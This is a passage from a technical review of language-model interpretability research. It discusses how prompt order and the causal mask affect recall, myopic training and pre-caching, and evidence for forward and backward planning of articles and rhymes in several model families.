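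Dream and Flan-T5 are more informative because they could do the task. Dream is especially useful because it doesn't have the gap that its parent, Qwen2.5-7B, has, although comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the mask. FalconMamba, a recurrent model that processes text from left to right without softmax attention, has a large gap. This suggests that the gap comes from a lack of access to later text, however the architecture imposes it.

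The gap was 6 to 7 points on LogiQA and SciQ, where the passages are short, and 21 to 25 points on the two parts of RACE. With the passage last, the decoders did about as well as with no passage. Ok and Lee describe the context as effectively inaccessible in this order, which is too strong because the last position can still attend to the passage. In a separate test on SQuAD, where models write the answer themselves, ten decoders scored 49.5 with the question before the passage and 17.3 without the passage.

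### Intervening on the options

Ok and Lee then tried to create the gap in the better order and close it in the worse one.

They first kept the context in front but used attention knockout to stop the options from attending to it. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. Next, they ran both orders and, in the middle-to-late layers, replaced the options' states in the worse order with those from the better one. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Finally, they repeated the options after the context without modifying the model, which raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

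They report that blocking had a similar effect in every family, but the averages below, calculated from their results for individual models, are less uniform.

| Family | Gap between orders | Blocking options from context | Patching option states | Repeating options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (6 models) | 13.0 | −12.6 | −1.0 | +7.7 |
| Qwen (11 models) | 15.7 | −40.1 | +9.2 | +7.4 |
| Gemma (4 models) | 14.4 | −11.5 | +7.5 | +11.2 |
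| All 21 | 14.7 | −26.8 | +6.0 | +8.2 |

In Llama and Gemma, blocking reduced accuracy nearly as much as changing the order did, as the mask explanation predicts. In Qwen, blocking reduced accuracy more than twice as much as changing the order did and left several models at chance. Neither blocked options nor options placed before the passage have access to it, so lack of access cannot explain the additional loss. The intervention probably disrupted Qwen models in some other way, and the headline figure of 26.8 points overstates the mask's effect.

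Patching made four of the six Llama models worse. Where patching helped, the improvement shows that the option states from the better order contain something useful, but this could be evidence from the passage or just a marker of the right answer. Repeating the options helped all 21 models on average and closed a little over half of the gap.

Ok and Lee also asked the models to reason step by step, since the words a model writes come after both the options and the passage. The average gap between the two orders halved to 7.5 points, but only because accuracy fell in both orders and fell more in the better one. The scoring method also changed. The evidence is clearer for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a commercial model. Reasoning raised its accuracy with the passage last from 75.5% to 90.9% and shrank the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0.

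### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeating the prompt lets a decoder use the question when it processes the subject, without putting the question first. In "Marie Curie was born in. Marie Curie was born in", the second "Curie" can attend to the first "born". The repetition doesn't change the state at the first "Curie", so one prompt provides states computed with and without the question.

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) proposes repeating the input for recurrent models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. A model that reads Galileo's biography after being asked when he moved to Florence has to keep only that fact, while one that reads the biography first has to keep every fact it might be asked about.

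They formalised this with a task in which a model reads set A, then set B, and finds the elements in both. A model that reads the sets once must store A, so it needs more memory when the larger set comes first. They proved that some recurrent models, if they read the input twice, need memory only in proportion to the smaller set, whichever comes first.

Repeating the document and the question improved accuracy on six tasks by an average of 11.0 points. Shortage of memory can't be the only reason repetition helps, because Arora and colleagues also found large gains in transformers, which keep the states of all earlier tokens. Two transformers, each with 1.3 billion parameters, improved from 42.5% to 51.1% and from 47.8% to 57.8%. Ok and Lee's explanation does not depend on limited memory.

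Later tests on transformers mostly show the same effect. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt for seven commercial and open models. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition did significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly worse. It helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question, as the mask explanation predicts. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition won 5 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often start their reasoning by restating the prompt.

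The largest gains came on custom tasks designed to benefit from repetition. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was given 50 names and then asked for the 25th, repetition raised its accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Gains on ordinary benchmarks can be small. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that repetition raised Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy from 66.9% to 68.5% but lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repeating only the tokens that were hardest to predict, about 15% of the prompt, gave an average of 68.3%.

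Repeating only the question seems to help less. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets, and Arora reports in a blog post, also called *Just read twice*, that repeating everything appeared to work better. This fits the mask explanation if the extra question comes after the document, because it then can't change the document's states.

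### Other reasons why order might matter

Models may do better with one order because it is more common in the training text and therefore more familiar. Ok and Lee argue against this because the accuracy gap between the orders was almost the same in base models (14.7 points) and instruction-tuned ones (14.1). Giving the models five worked examples in the worse order also raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These tests are weak evidence of how often each order appears in the much larger pretraining text. A better control is to fine-tune the decoder on equal numbers of examples in both orders and then test it on new facts. If the gap persists, familiarity is a less likely cause.

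Moving the question also changes how far it is from the point where the model answers. On SQuAD, Ok and Lee's decoders scored 61.2 with the passage first and 49.5 with the question first, even though putting the question first lets the model read the passage selectively. The model may do better when the question is close to the answer. Distance could also explain why the gap in the multiple-choice tests was 22.4 points when the correct option was A but 9.9 when it was D. None of the four options had access to the passage, but D was nearest to it.

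A controlled comparison keeps the question at the end of both prompts and adds a copy at the front of one. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) used this design. With the added copy, models became almost perfect at looking up a key in a long list of key-value pairs, but they barely improved at answering questions about several documents.

**Prompt length.** That design makes one prompt longer than the other, as repetition does. Leviathan and colleagues controlled for length by padding prompts with full stops, which did not improve accuracy. For Marie Curie, the experimenter could put a heading of the same number of tokens in front of every prompt:

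- "Birthplace: Marie Curie was born in"
- "Spouse: Marie Curie was born in"
- "Note: Marie Curie was born in"

The wording after the heading is the same in all three prompts, so this also avoids the change from "was born in" to "birthplace". If the decoder uses the heading when it processes the name, her spouse should be easier to read from the state at "Curie" in the second prompt than in the first.

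Repetition gives the model extra computation, since its second pass over the name can build on the results of the first. Padding with full stops matches the length but gives the model nothing useful to process. A stricter control would repeat the subject with a different question, as in "Marie Curie was married to. Marie Curie was born in". The model would then process her name twice in both conditions, but the relevant question would come before the second name in only one of them.

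### What an accuracy gap leaves out

Even with these controls, accuracy does not show what the subject state contains. If a decoder answers "Warsaw" equally often in both orders, it might have looked up many attributes at "Curie" each time, only her birthplace when the question came first, or nothing until the last position.

The relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, which do not depend on the subject state, may also contribute to a correct answer. A prompt that makes the relation easier for these heads to use could improve accuracy without changing the subject state.

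A performance gap between the two orders is no easier to interpret. In the worse order in Ok and Lee's experiment, the mask keeps information from the passage out of the options' states, whatever the size of the gap. The gap measures how much worse the model performs without that information. To find out whether a decoder precomputes less when the question comes before the subject, the experimenter has to count the attributes in the subject state in both orders.

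## Testing whether training rewards preparation for later tokens

Counting the attributes in a decoder's state at "Curie" would not explain why the model learned to look them up there. Next-token training scores that state on how well it predicts the next word, which is often "was", and Curie's birthplace does little to help predict "was".

Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. Suppose having "Warsaw" in the state at "Curie" doesn't help the model predict "was" but makes the answer easier to produce after "born in". If the model learned the lookup because of that later benefit, it is pre-caching. Now suppose the state also encodes that Curie is dead, which helps the model choose "was" over "is" immediately and happens to help again when the sentence reaches "and died in". That would be a breadcrumb, because the immediate benefit was enough for the model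 to learn it.

The difference between breadcrumbs and pre-caching affects what we should expect from a bidirectional model. If the attributes a decoder represents at the name are breadcrumbs, a model trained without a loss at the name might lack them, whatever its attention mask. If they come from pre-caching, the decoder learned to represent them from the losses on later words, and masked training can provide a similar signal.

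An earlier blog post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, treats the early lookup of facts as a clear case of preparation. A model given "The Eiffel Tower" retrieves the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". But the same facts also help predict the words right after the name in "the Eiffel Tower in Paris" and "Marie Curie, the Polish-born physicist". Subject enrichment could therefore be pre-caching, breadcrumbs or a mixture, and telling them apart requires changing the training.

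### Splitting the gradient

Training adjusts a model's weights using the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. A decoder uses the same weights θ at every position. To see where the training signal comes from, imagine that each position i has its own copy, θᵢ, and let ℓⱼ be the loss on the token that follows position j. Under a causal mask, ℓⱼ depends only on the copies at positions 1 to j. By the chain rule, the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for all the copies:

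gradient = sum of ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ over all i + sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all i < j

The terms ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ train each position on its own prediction. The terms ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ with j > i reward pre-caching, because they train position i to help with a later prediction. If each word is one token, "Marie Curie was born in" gives five own-loss terms and ten later-loss terms. The copy of the parameters at "Curie" gets one term from its own prediction of "was" and three from the later predictions of "born", "in" and "Warsaw".

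Myopic training removes the later-loss terms by treating earlier states as constants when calculating the gradient. The model still computes its output as usual, with each position attending to earlier states. The loss on "Warsaw" can then train the model to make better use at "in" of whatever the state at "Curie" contains, but it can't train the model to put anything new there.

Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a myopic model under certain conditions. One of these conditions, strong convexity, does not hold for neural networks, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its result.

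### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

A set of weights θ̃ is myopic if no other weights would give a lower total of own losses while the earlier states stay as θ̃ produces them:

θ̃ minimises, over θ, the sum of ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

The myopia gap is the lowest loss that a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss that any model of the same design can reach. Experimenters estimate it by training a myopic model and an ordinary one, then subtracting the ordinary model's loss from the myopic model's. A gap near zero means a model can perform about as well using only breadcrumbs.

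The gap between ordinary and myopic training can be small even when the ordinary model does a lot of preparation. Suppose myopic training improves predictions by 0.5 because each position computes only what its own prediction needs, and worsens them by 0.6 because earlier positions no longer prepare for later ones. The gap is only 0.1, although the ordinary model loses a good deal of accuracy on current predictions to improve later ones.

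The local myopia bonus measures that sacrifice in a particular ordinary model. The experimenter freezes the model and trains a second one, which takes all its earlier states from the frozen model and learns only to predict the next token. The bonus is the amount by which the second model's loss is lower. It doesn't measure how much the model prepares, because preparation may not require a sacrifice. Readers commenting on the earlier blog post pointed out that a model has to trade one prediction against another only when its capacity is limited. If "was" is easy to predict, a decoder might look up Curie's birthplace with capacity it doesn't otherwise need, and the bonus would be zero.

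### Tasks that require preparation

Wu and colleagues first tested myopic training on their task of summing sin(10x) over the ten preceding inputs. At each position, the target is this sum with probability p and the current input otherwise. The table gives the loss divided by p. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| p | Ordinary training | Myopic training | Chance that a given sine is never needed |
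|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 0% |

After the first layer, a linear probe could recover the sine of each position's own input from the ordinary model's state at that position, but not the sines of earlier inputs. We would expect this if the model computed each sine in advance and added them up later. Because sin(10x) has almost no linear relationship with x, the probe could not have computed the sine from x alone.

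The row for p = 0.01 is the most relevant to factual recall. The model learned to compute the sines even though nine in ten of them were never needed. Most of the facts a model stores about Marie Curie are likewise irrelevant to any one passage, and this result suggests that training may reward looking them up even if they are only used occasionally.

Multiplication is a less artificial example. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic one 26%.

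They also trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. Padding zeros are trivial to predict, so nearly all the useful work a model could do at those positions is for later tokens. Longer padding improved the ordinary model, which then solved 99% of problems with two five-digit numbers. The myopic model's accuracy on these problems fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model did no useful work at the extra zeros and had more difficulty attending to the relevant digits.

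### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For natural language, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, each cut to 64 tokens. As a baseline, they trained a model in which no position could attend to earlier ones.

| Model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic (earlier states from the ordinary model) | 3.26 |
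| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model's perplexity is about 13% higher than the ordinary model's. Access to earlier states lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 (from 5.33 to 3.28) and the myopic model's by 1.93 (from 5.33 to 3.40), so the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit of context. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model of this size mostly leaves breadcrumbs.

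That seems right for the loss as a whole, but the 94% is easy to over-interpret. Much of the benefit of context comes from knowing which words came before, and a position can get that information from the initial vectors of earlier tokens, without any computation at earlier positions. A better baseline would let each position attend only to those initial vectors. Comparing that baseline with the ordinary model would show how much computed features contribute, and the myopic model would show how much of this contribution remains without pre-caching.

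The models' relative performance also changes with position, which the average doesn't show. When Wu and colleagues tested both models on passages from books, the myopic model did better at the start of the text and fell behind as the text got longer. Because the experiment used at most 64 tokens of context, it may understate how much pre-caching helps in longer documents.

Few tokens in ordinary text are answers to factual questions, so a model could lose its early fact lookups with little effect on its average loss. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the myopic GPT-2 still built up a subject's attributes at the last token of its name. That measurement would be the most direct test of whether subject enrichment depends on pre-caching.

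### Larger models

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million upwards, the gap in loss grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. Nanda and colleagues used the same 2.8-billion-parameter model when they found athletes' sports encoded at the end of the athletes' names.

The evidence for Pythia is weaker than for GPT-2. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, and Wu and colleagues didn't train the models from scratch, because 10 million passages would have been too few for the larger ones. They started from Pythia's published weights, which came from ordinary training, and continued with either ordinary or myopic training. The myopic models therefore began with whatever pre-caching the originals had learned. The measured gap is too small if they kept some of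 it, and too large if the new training rule disrupted them and they hadn't yet recovered. That disruption might well be worse in bigger models.

A myopic model may need more training than an ordinary one to reach its best performance. *Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens* (2024) includes an author's reply that equal training can only disadvantage the myopic model and so strengthens the finding of little pre-caching in GPT-2. This is a fair defence of the GPT-2 result. For Pythia, the same disadvantage would weaken the evidence for pre-caching, which is that the myopic models did worse.

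The informal experiments in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* avoid the problem of inherited weights. They compared four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on the same data with settings tuned separately for each design. Myopia reduced performance only minimally in the smallest model, but the reduction grew with scale. This agrees with the GPT-2 and Pythia results, but the post gives no figures and cautions against treating the experiments as strong evidence.

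Even in a larger model, the own-loss terms may dominate training. In checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the own-loss part of the gradient was consistently larger than the part from later losses. A smaller gradient component can still produce features if it consistently points in the same direction, so this doesn't show that pre-caching was unimportant.

### Tracing a feature back to its training signal

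The myopia gap describes a whole model. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked instead which part of the gradient produced a particular feature. For a hidden state at one position and layer, they split the gradient into three parts:

- The direct part passes through that state and comes from the loss on the next token.
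- The pre-cached part passes through that state and comes from later losses.
- The shared part doesn't pass through that state at all. It matters because the model uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns elsewhere can change what it computes here.

Myopic training blocks the pre-cached part but not the shared part. A myopic model might therefore still look up Curie's birthplace at her name in every sentence, because it learned to do so from sentences where the next word depended on her birthplace.

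To attribute a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model, fit a linear probe for the feature, and then repeat the training with the same starting weights and data order. At each update they compare the probe's reading with its reading in the finished model:

mismatch = ½ (current reading − final reading)²

The influence of a part of the gradient is the rate at which a small training step along that part would reduce the mismatch. The sum of a part's influence over the whole run measures how much that part contributed to the feature. The second run is necessary because the probe doesn't exist until the first has finished.

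They applied this to a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Some squares affect which moves are legal next, while others make no difference to the next prediction. The model represented both kinds, though it represented the squares that matter better. These are 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
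|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares with no bearing on the next move, the pre-cached influence was positive, but the shared influence was probably larger. The results come from one model, and Rofin and colleagues found them noisy across positions. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a feature with no immediate use must be there to help predict later tokens.

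Success in one artificial task depended on pre-caching. The model had to find which token most often followed "A" in a random sequence, which requires one layer to mark the positions after each "A" and another to use the marks. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, so myopic training doesn't reward a model for making them. Myopic models reached 76% accuracy, compared with 99% for ordinary ones.

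The results on language are harder to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues. Rofin and colleagues trained small four-layer models on simple children's stories and got losses of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap in GPT-2. The models learned parts of speech and grammatical roles mainly through the direct part of the gradient, and probes could read these features about equally well in myopic models. The pre-cached part had more influence than the direct part on only one feature they studied, the token's position in the original story, and only in the middle layers.

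The difference in text and model size may account for some of the larger gap. The two groups also block the gradient differently, which may contribute. Wu and colleagues block it before the model computes keys and values from an earlier state, so the weights that compute them can still learn from the later loss. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after that step. If their code matches the description, those weights learn only from each position's attention to itself, and the myopic model would be bad at reading earlier states in addition to not being trained to prepare them. The 0.76 would then overstate the value of pre-caching.

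### Pre-caching and look-ahead in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model twice is too expensive, so for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They removed one feature at a time from a hidden state and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and the later ones by 0.1 in total, Q is 0.5. A high Q suggests pre-caching. Among the 14,565 features tested, those with extreme values, high or low, often related to code or other formal structure. A feature for class and method definitions had a Q of about 13,700, while one for the word "An" had a Q of 0.011.

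Rofin and colleagues then tested whether pre-caching explains look-ahead, the finding that hidden states can be used to predict tokens beyond the next one. They trained linear maps from Gemma's hidden states to tokens up to five places further on, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the maps' most important directions. At every distance, features with a higher Q aligned less closely. Pre-cached features therefore contributed less to look-ahead than directly useful ones, and Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

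The experiment is good evidence that a probe's success in predicting later tokens need not reflect pre-caching, but weaker evidence about how much pre-caching there is. A linear map trained on general text will favour features that are useful in many contexts, and a feature that matters only in certain kinds of code would have little effect on it. Q also describes the finished model rather than its training, and the measurement covered only ten tokens after the feature. The experiment also does not show whether Gemma uses the information that the maps read, which studies such as *Where's the Plan?* test with rhymes.

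### Why the test does not carry over to masked models

Neither group trained a masked model, so the effect of myopic training on one has to be inferred from the loss. LLaDA's loss, as given in *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), covers only the masked positions. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) proves that visible tokens also contribute zero to the loss in a variant with several kinds of mask. *Reconsidering Positional Supervision in Masked Diffusion Language Model Training* (2026) and *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describe fine-tuning in which the whole prompt stays visible and only response tokens are masked, so a name in the prompt never has a loss of its own.

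The gradient splits differently as a result. Take a passage of 64 tokens with half of them masked, and again give each position its own copy of the weights. In a decoder, the same passage would give 64 own-loss terms and 2,016 later-loss terms. In the masked model, each of the 32 losses can affect the copies at all 64 positions:

| Where the weights act | Which loss trains them | Number of terms |
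|---|---|---|
| Masked position | Its own | 32 |
| Masked position | Another masked position's | 992 |
| Visible position | A masked position's | 1,024 |

Whatever the model learns from these signals to compute at a visible "Curie" helps with predictions at other positions. The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs has no clear meaning there, because there is no current prediction that a feature could help or fail to help.

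Applying myopic training unchanged would remove the entire training signal at visible positions. The model would probably do much worse, but the gap would measure the value of training those positions at all, so it would not be comparable with GPT-2's gap of 0.12.

This does not imply that a masked model looks up many facts at a name. In "Marie Curie was born in [MASK]", the loss rewards finding her birthplace but not looking up her husband. If "was born in" is masked too, more facts about her could help predict the missing words. We therefore expect text with many masks to reward a broader lookup than text with few.

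Dream and BERT are partial exceptions. Dream's training does compute a loss at a visible "Curie" when the next word is masked. BERT's training also computes a loss at the sampled tokens that it leaves unchanged, which make up 1.5% of all tokens.

Shared weights complicate the argument for every masked model, because the state at a visible name depends on more than the training signal that reaches it directly. A name that is visible in one pass may be masked in another, and the same MLPs process it both times. A model might learn at masked positions to associate people with their countries, because this helps it fill those positions in, and then make the same association at visible names.

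### What an adapted test would block

An adapted test could begin with the masked positions, since the model predicts a token at each one. The experimenter would treat a masked position's state as a constant whenever another position attends to it. Masked positions would then learn only from their own losses, while visible positions would still learn from all of them. The rise in loss would show how much masked positions learn to contribute to one another's predictions. This rise might not be small, since He and colleagues found that positions not yet filled contribute to the computation.

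Visible positions need a different rule because their gradients must come from another position's loss. One option is to assign each masked position to itself and each visible position to the next masked position on its right, or to the nearest one on its left if there are none on its right. The experimenter would then block gradients between positions with different assignments and leave the forward pass unchanged.

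Suppose a training sentence is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and married Pierre", with "born" and "Pierre" masked. Under this rule, the state at "Curie" would learn from the loss on "born" but not from the loss on "Pierre". This resembles the signal a myopic decoder gets at the name. If a model trained this way held fewer of Curie's attributes at her name than an ordinary masked model, the losses on more distant words must have trained the ordinary model to look them up.

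Blocking also weakens the training signal in general, so the experiment would need a control. The experimenter could randomly assign each visible token to a masked position, with a new assignment in every pass. Over many passes, each name would still receive training signal from both near and distant words, but from fewer of them at a time.

The experimenter could deal with shared weights by adapting another of Rofin and colleagues' methods, in which a decoder uses one set of weights before a chosen position and a different set after it. A masked model could use one set at visible positions and another at masked ones, so that nothing it learned at the masks could carry over to visible names. This would double the number of parameters, and the comparison model would need two sets as well.

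## Testing whether a decoder-only model plans a later word

A decoder can learn to prepare for later tokens without planning any particular word. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if a single representation both causes the model to write a specific later word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it (backward planning).

Backward planning is harder to establish. In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line constrains the last word of the second, so changing the model's representation of the first line's last word will usually change the rhyme. This would happen even if the model didn't use the rhyme until the end of the second line.

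### How the test works

The experimenter needs a prompt that almost determines a later word, and at least one earlier word that depends on it. The two standard choices are a noun that follows "a" or "an" and a rhyme at the end of a line. The test then has four steps:

1. Try to read the later word, or its rhyme, from hidden states that the model computes before writing it. Compare the result with other positions or with ordinary text.
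2. Change the representation at one position, either by patching in a state from a run that is heading for a different word or by steering, which adds a vector that pushes the state towards that word.
3. Check whether the model now writes the different word.
4. Check whether the words in between now suit that word better.

The fourth step needs care because an intervention can change the words in between without making them fit the new ending. A change in the article can also cause the change in the noun, rather than result from it. If steering changes "an" to "a" directly, the model may drop "elephant" only because it no longer fits the article. Supplying "a" in the prompt, without steering, shows how much of the change in the noun comes from the article alone.

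### An article that depends on the noun

Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions like "Someone who handles financial records is", of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. All the Qwen-3 models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. On the "an" cases, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always predicted "a", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% right.

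To find what caused these predictions, the researchers used transcoders, small networks trained to reproduce the output of each MLP from a large set of features. Only a few features are active on any input, and an experimenter can guess what each one represents from the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it promotes. The researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted the planned noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly.

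Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. Zeroing or multiplying the original features had little effect on the "a" cases, so a correct "a" is not evidence of planning, since the model may be using the more common article.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features affect "an" simply because the vector for "accountant" resembles the output vector for "an" and raises its score directly. When they changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. The planning features therefore act largely through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an".

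Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for the second task, where the model had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Planning features affected the verb there too. Some smaller models could work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so they failed to use the answer early enough. A Spanish version with "el" and "la" was less successful. The features in that version represented the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender.

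Boosting the planning features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. When these models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. This suggests that the models have a working mechanism but do not always activate it.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The article test covers planning only one word ahead. The best-known evidence of longer planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

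Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features and traced which of them contributed to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The final word changed when they suppressed both features and added one for "green", but only when they did this at the line break.

The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between by promoting features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model moved towards a phrase that suited "habit". These results meet both parts of the criterion, over a distance of several words.

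They also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This figure measures only forward planning, and the published lines vary in how well their earlier words lead up to the chosen one. "Upon the meadow's verdant green" leads up to its last word much better than "who tried to be helpful and green".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. The researchers present their examples as proof that the mechanism exists and warn that the selection is biased towards cases where their tools worked. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment because the model's weights are not public.

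### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

The larger models seemed to do little planning for most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active and caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line. Information about the rhyme's sound then moved from there into the second line and made a rhyming word more likely. This resembles the deferred lookup of a fact, because the model retrieves the information only shortly before it is needed.

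Researchers tested for planning by suppressing the original rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and adding those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

The test for backward planning used second lines written with and without steering. Each line had its last word removed, and the steered model then finished it. If steering had changed the earlier words to suit the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the lines written with steering. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after both sets of lines.

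When the model finished the lines without steering, it produced the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original lines and nearly 60% of the time after the steered ones. The difference could mean that the wording of the original lines made their rhyme more likely, but Hanna and Ameisen point out that the first figure is inflated because they selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully.

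Signs of planning did appear over shorter distances. A few circuits contained features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". Steering with these features in simple children's stories sometimes led the model to write a whole phrase that suited the word, and this happened more often in larger models. The features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results were sensitive to steering strength.

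### Forward and backward planning in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged the model's state over 85 first lines that ended in it, then computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the original rhyme)

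They added this vector at one token in one layer, choosing the token and layer that worked best for each model and pair of rhymes. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced a correct rhyme without steering.

One test for backward planning removes the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then has the model complete the second line. For example, if the first line ended in "brick", the model might complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", even though it can no longer attend to the first line. If the remaining words of the second line set up the rhyme, the model should produce words that rhyme with "brick" more often than words with other rhymes.

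Steering made the new rhyme more likely in all 23 models. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. The first line's topic cannot easily explain this result, because the topic stays the same in the steered test. Without steering, a first line about a dark night could favour words such as "light" through its topic alone.

In one example, after "And stood for years, enduring", Gemma 2 9B favoured "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" when steered towards the sound in "rain". In four such examples, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect. They attended to the last word of the first line and to the line break, and usually contributed significantly only towards the end of the second line.

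Maar and colleagues also tested the choice between "a" and "an", using 20 pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart". In all 23 models, steering at the end of a question towards one noun changed both the answer and the article as expected. But the averaged states for "eye" and "heart" may also differ in how strongly they promote "an". The vector could then change the article directly, without a plan for the noun.

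A smaller test on Gemma 3 27B bears on this problem. The model answered questions such as how many keys were left, with answers beginning "Now there". When the right answer was 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. The model never wrote "1" when given "is" without steering, so the verb alone did not cause the number. When the right answer was 1, steering towards 3 produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never "3", so most of that effect was probably on the verb itself.

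### Where the model holds the rhyme

If a model plans a rhyme, it could represent the plan at the last word of the first line, at the line break, or at both. *Where's the Plan?* tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to find out which. The study first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's state at each position. In general text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequency alone would allow. They did much better in couplets, where the rhyming word was also about eight tokens past the line break.

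The information was concentrated at the last word and the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break clearly outperformed one at the first word of the second line. Most of the smaller Qwen and Llama models showed no clear difference between the two probes. Gemma-3 showed a clear difference at every size, and it grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion.

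Activation patching gave a very different result. The study swapped in states from first lines with another ending, such as "fear" in place of "fright", and counted how often the second line took the substituted rhyme. These are the rates when it patched every layer at one position:

| Model | Probe advantage at the line break | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
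| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. In single-layer patching, the last word influenced the rhyme in the early layers but lost most of that influence around layer 30. The line break then became more influential, peaking at layer 33, where patching it changed the rhyme in 63% of cases. With only five pairs of prompts, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other models is large.

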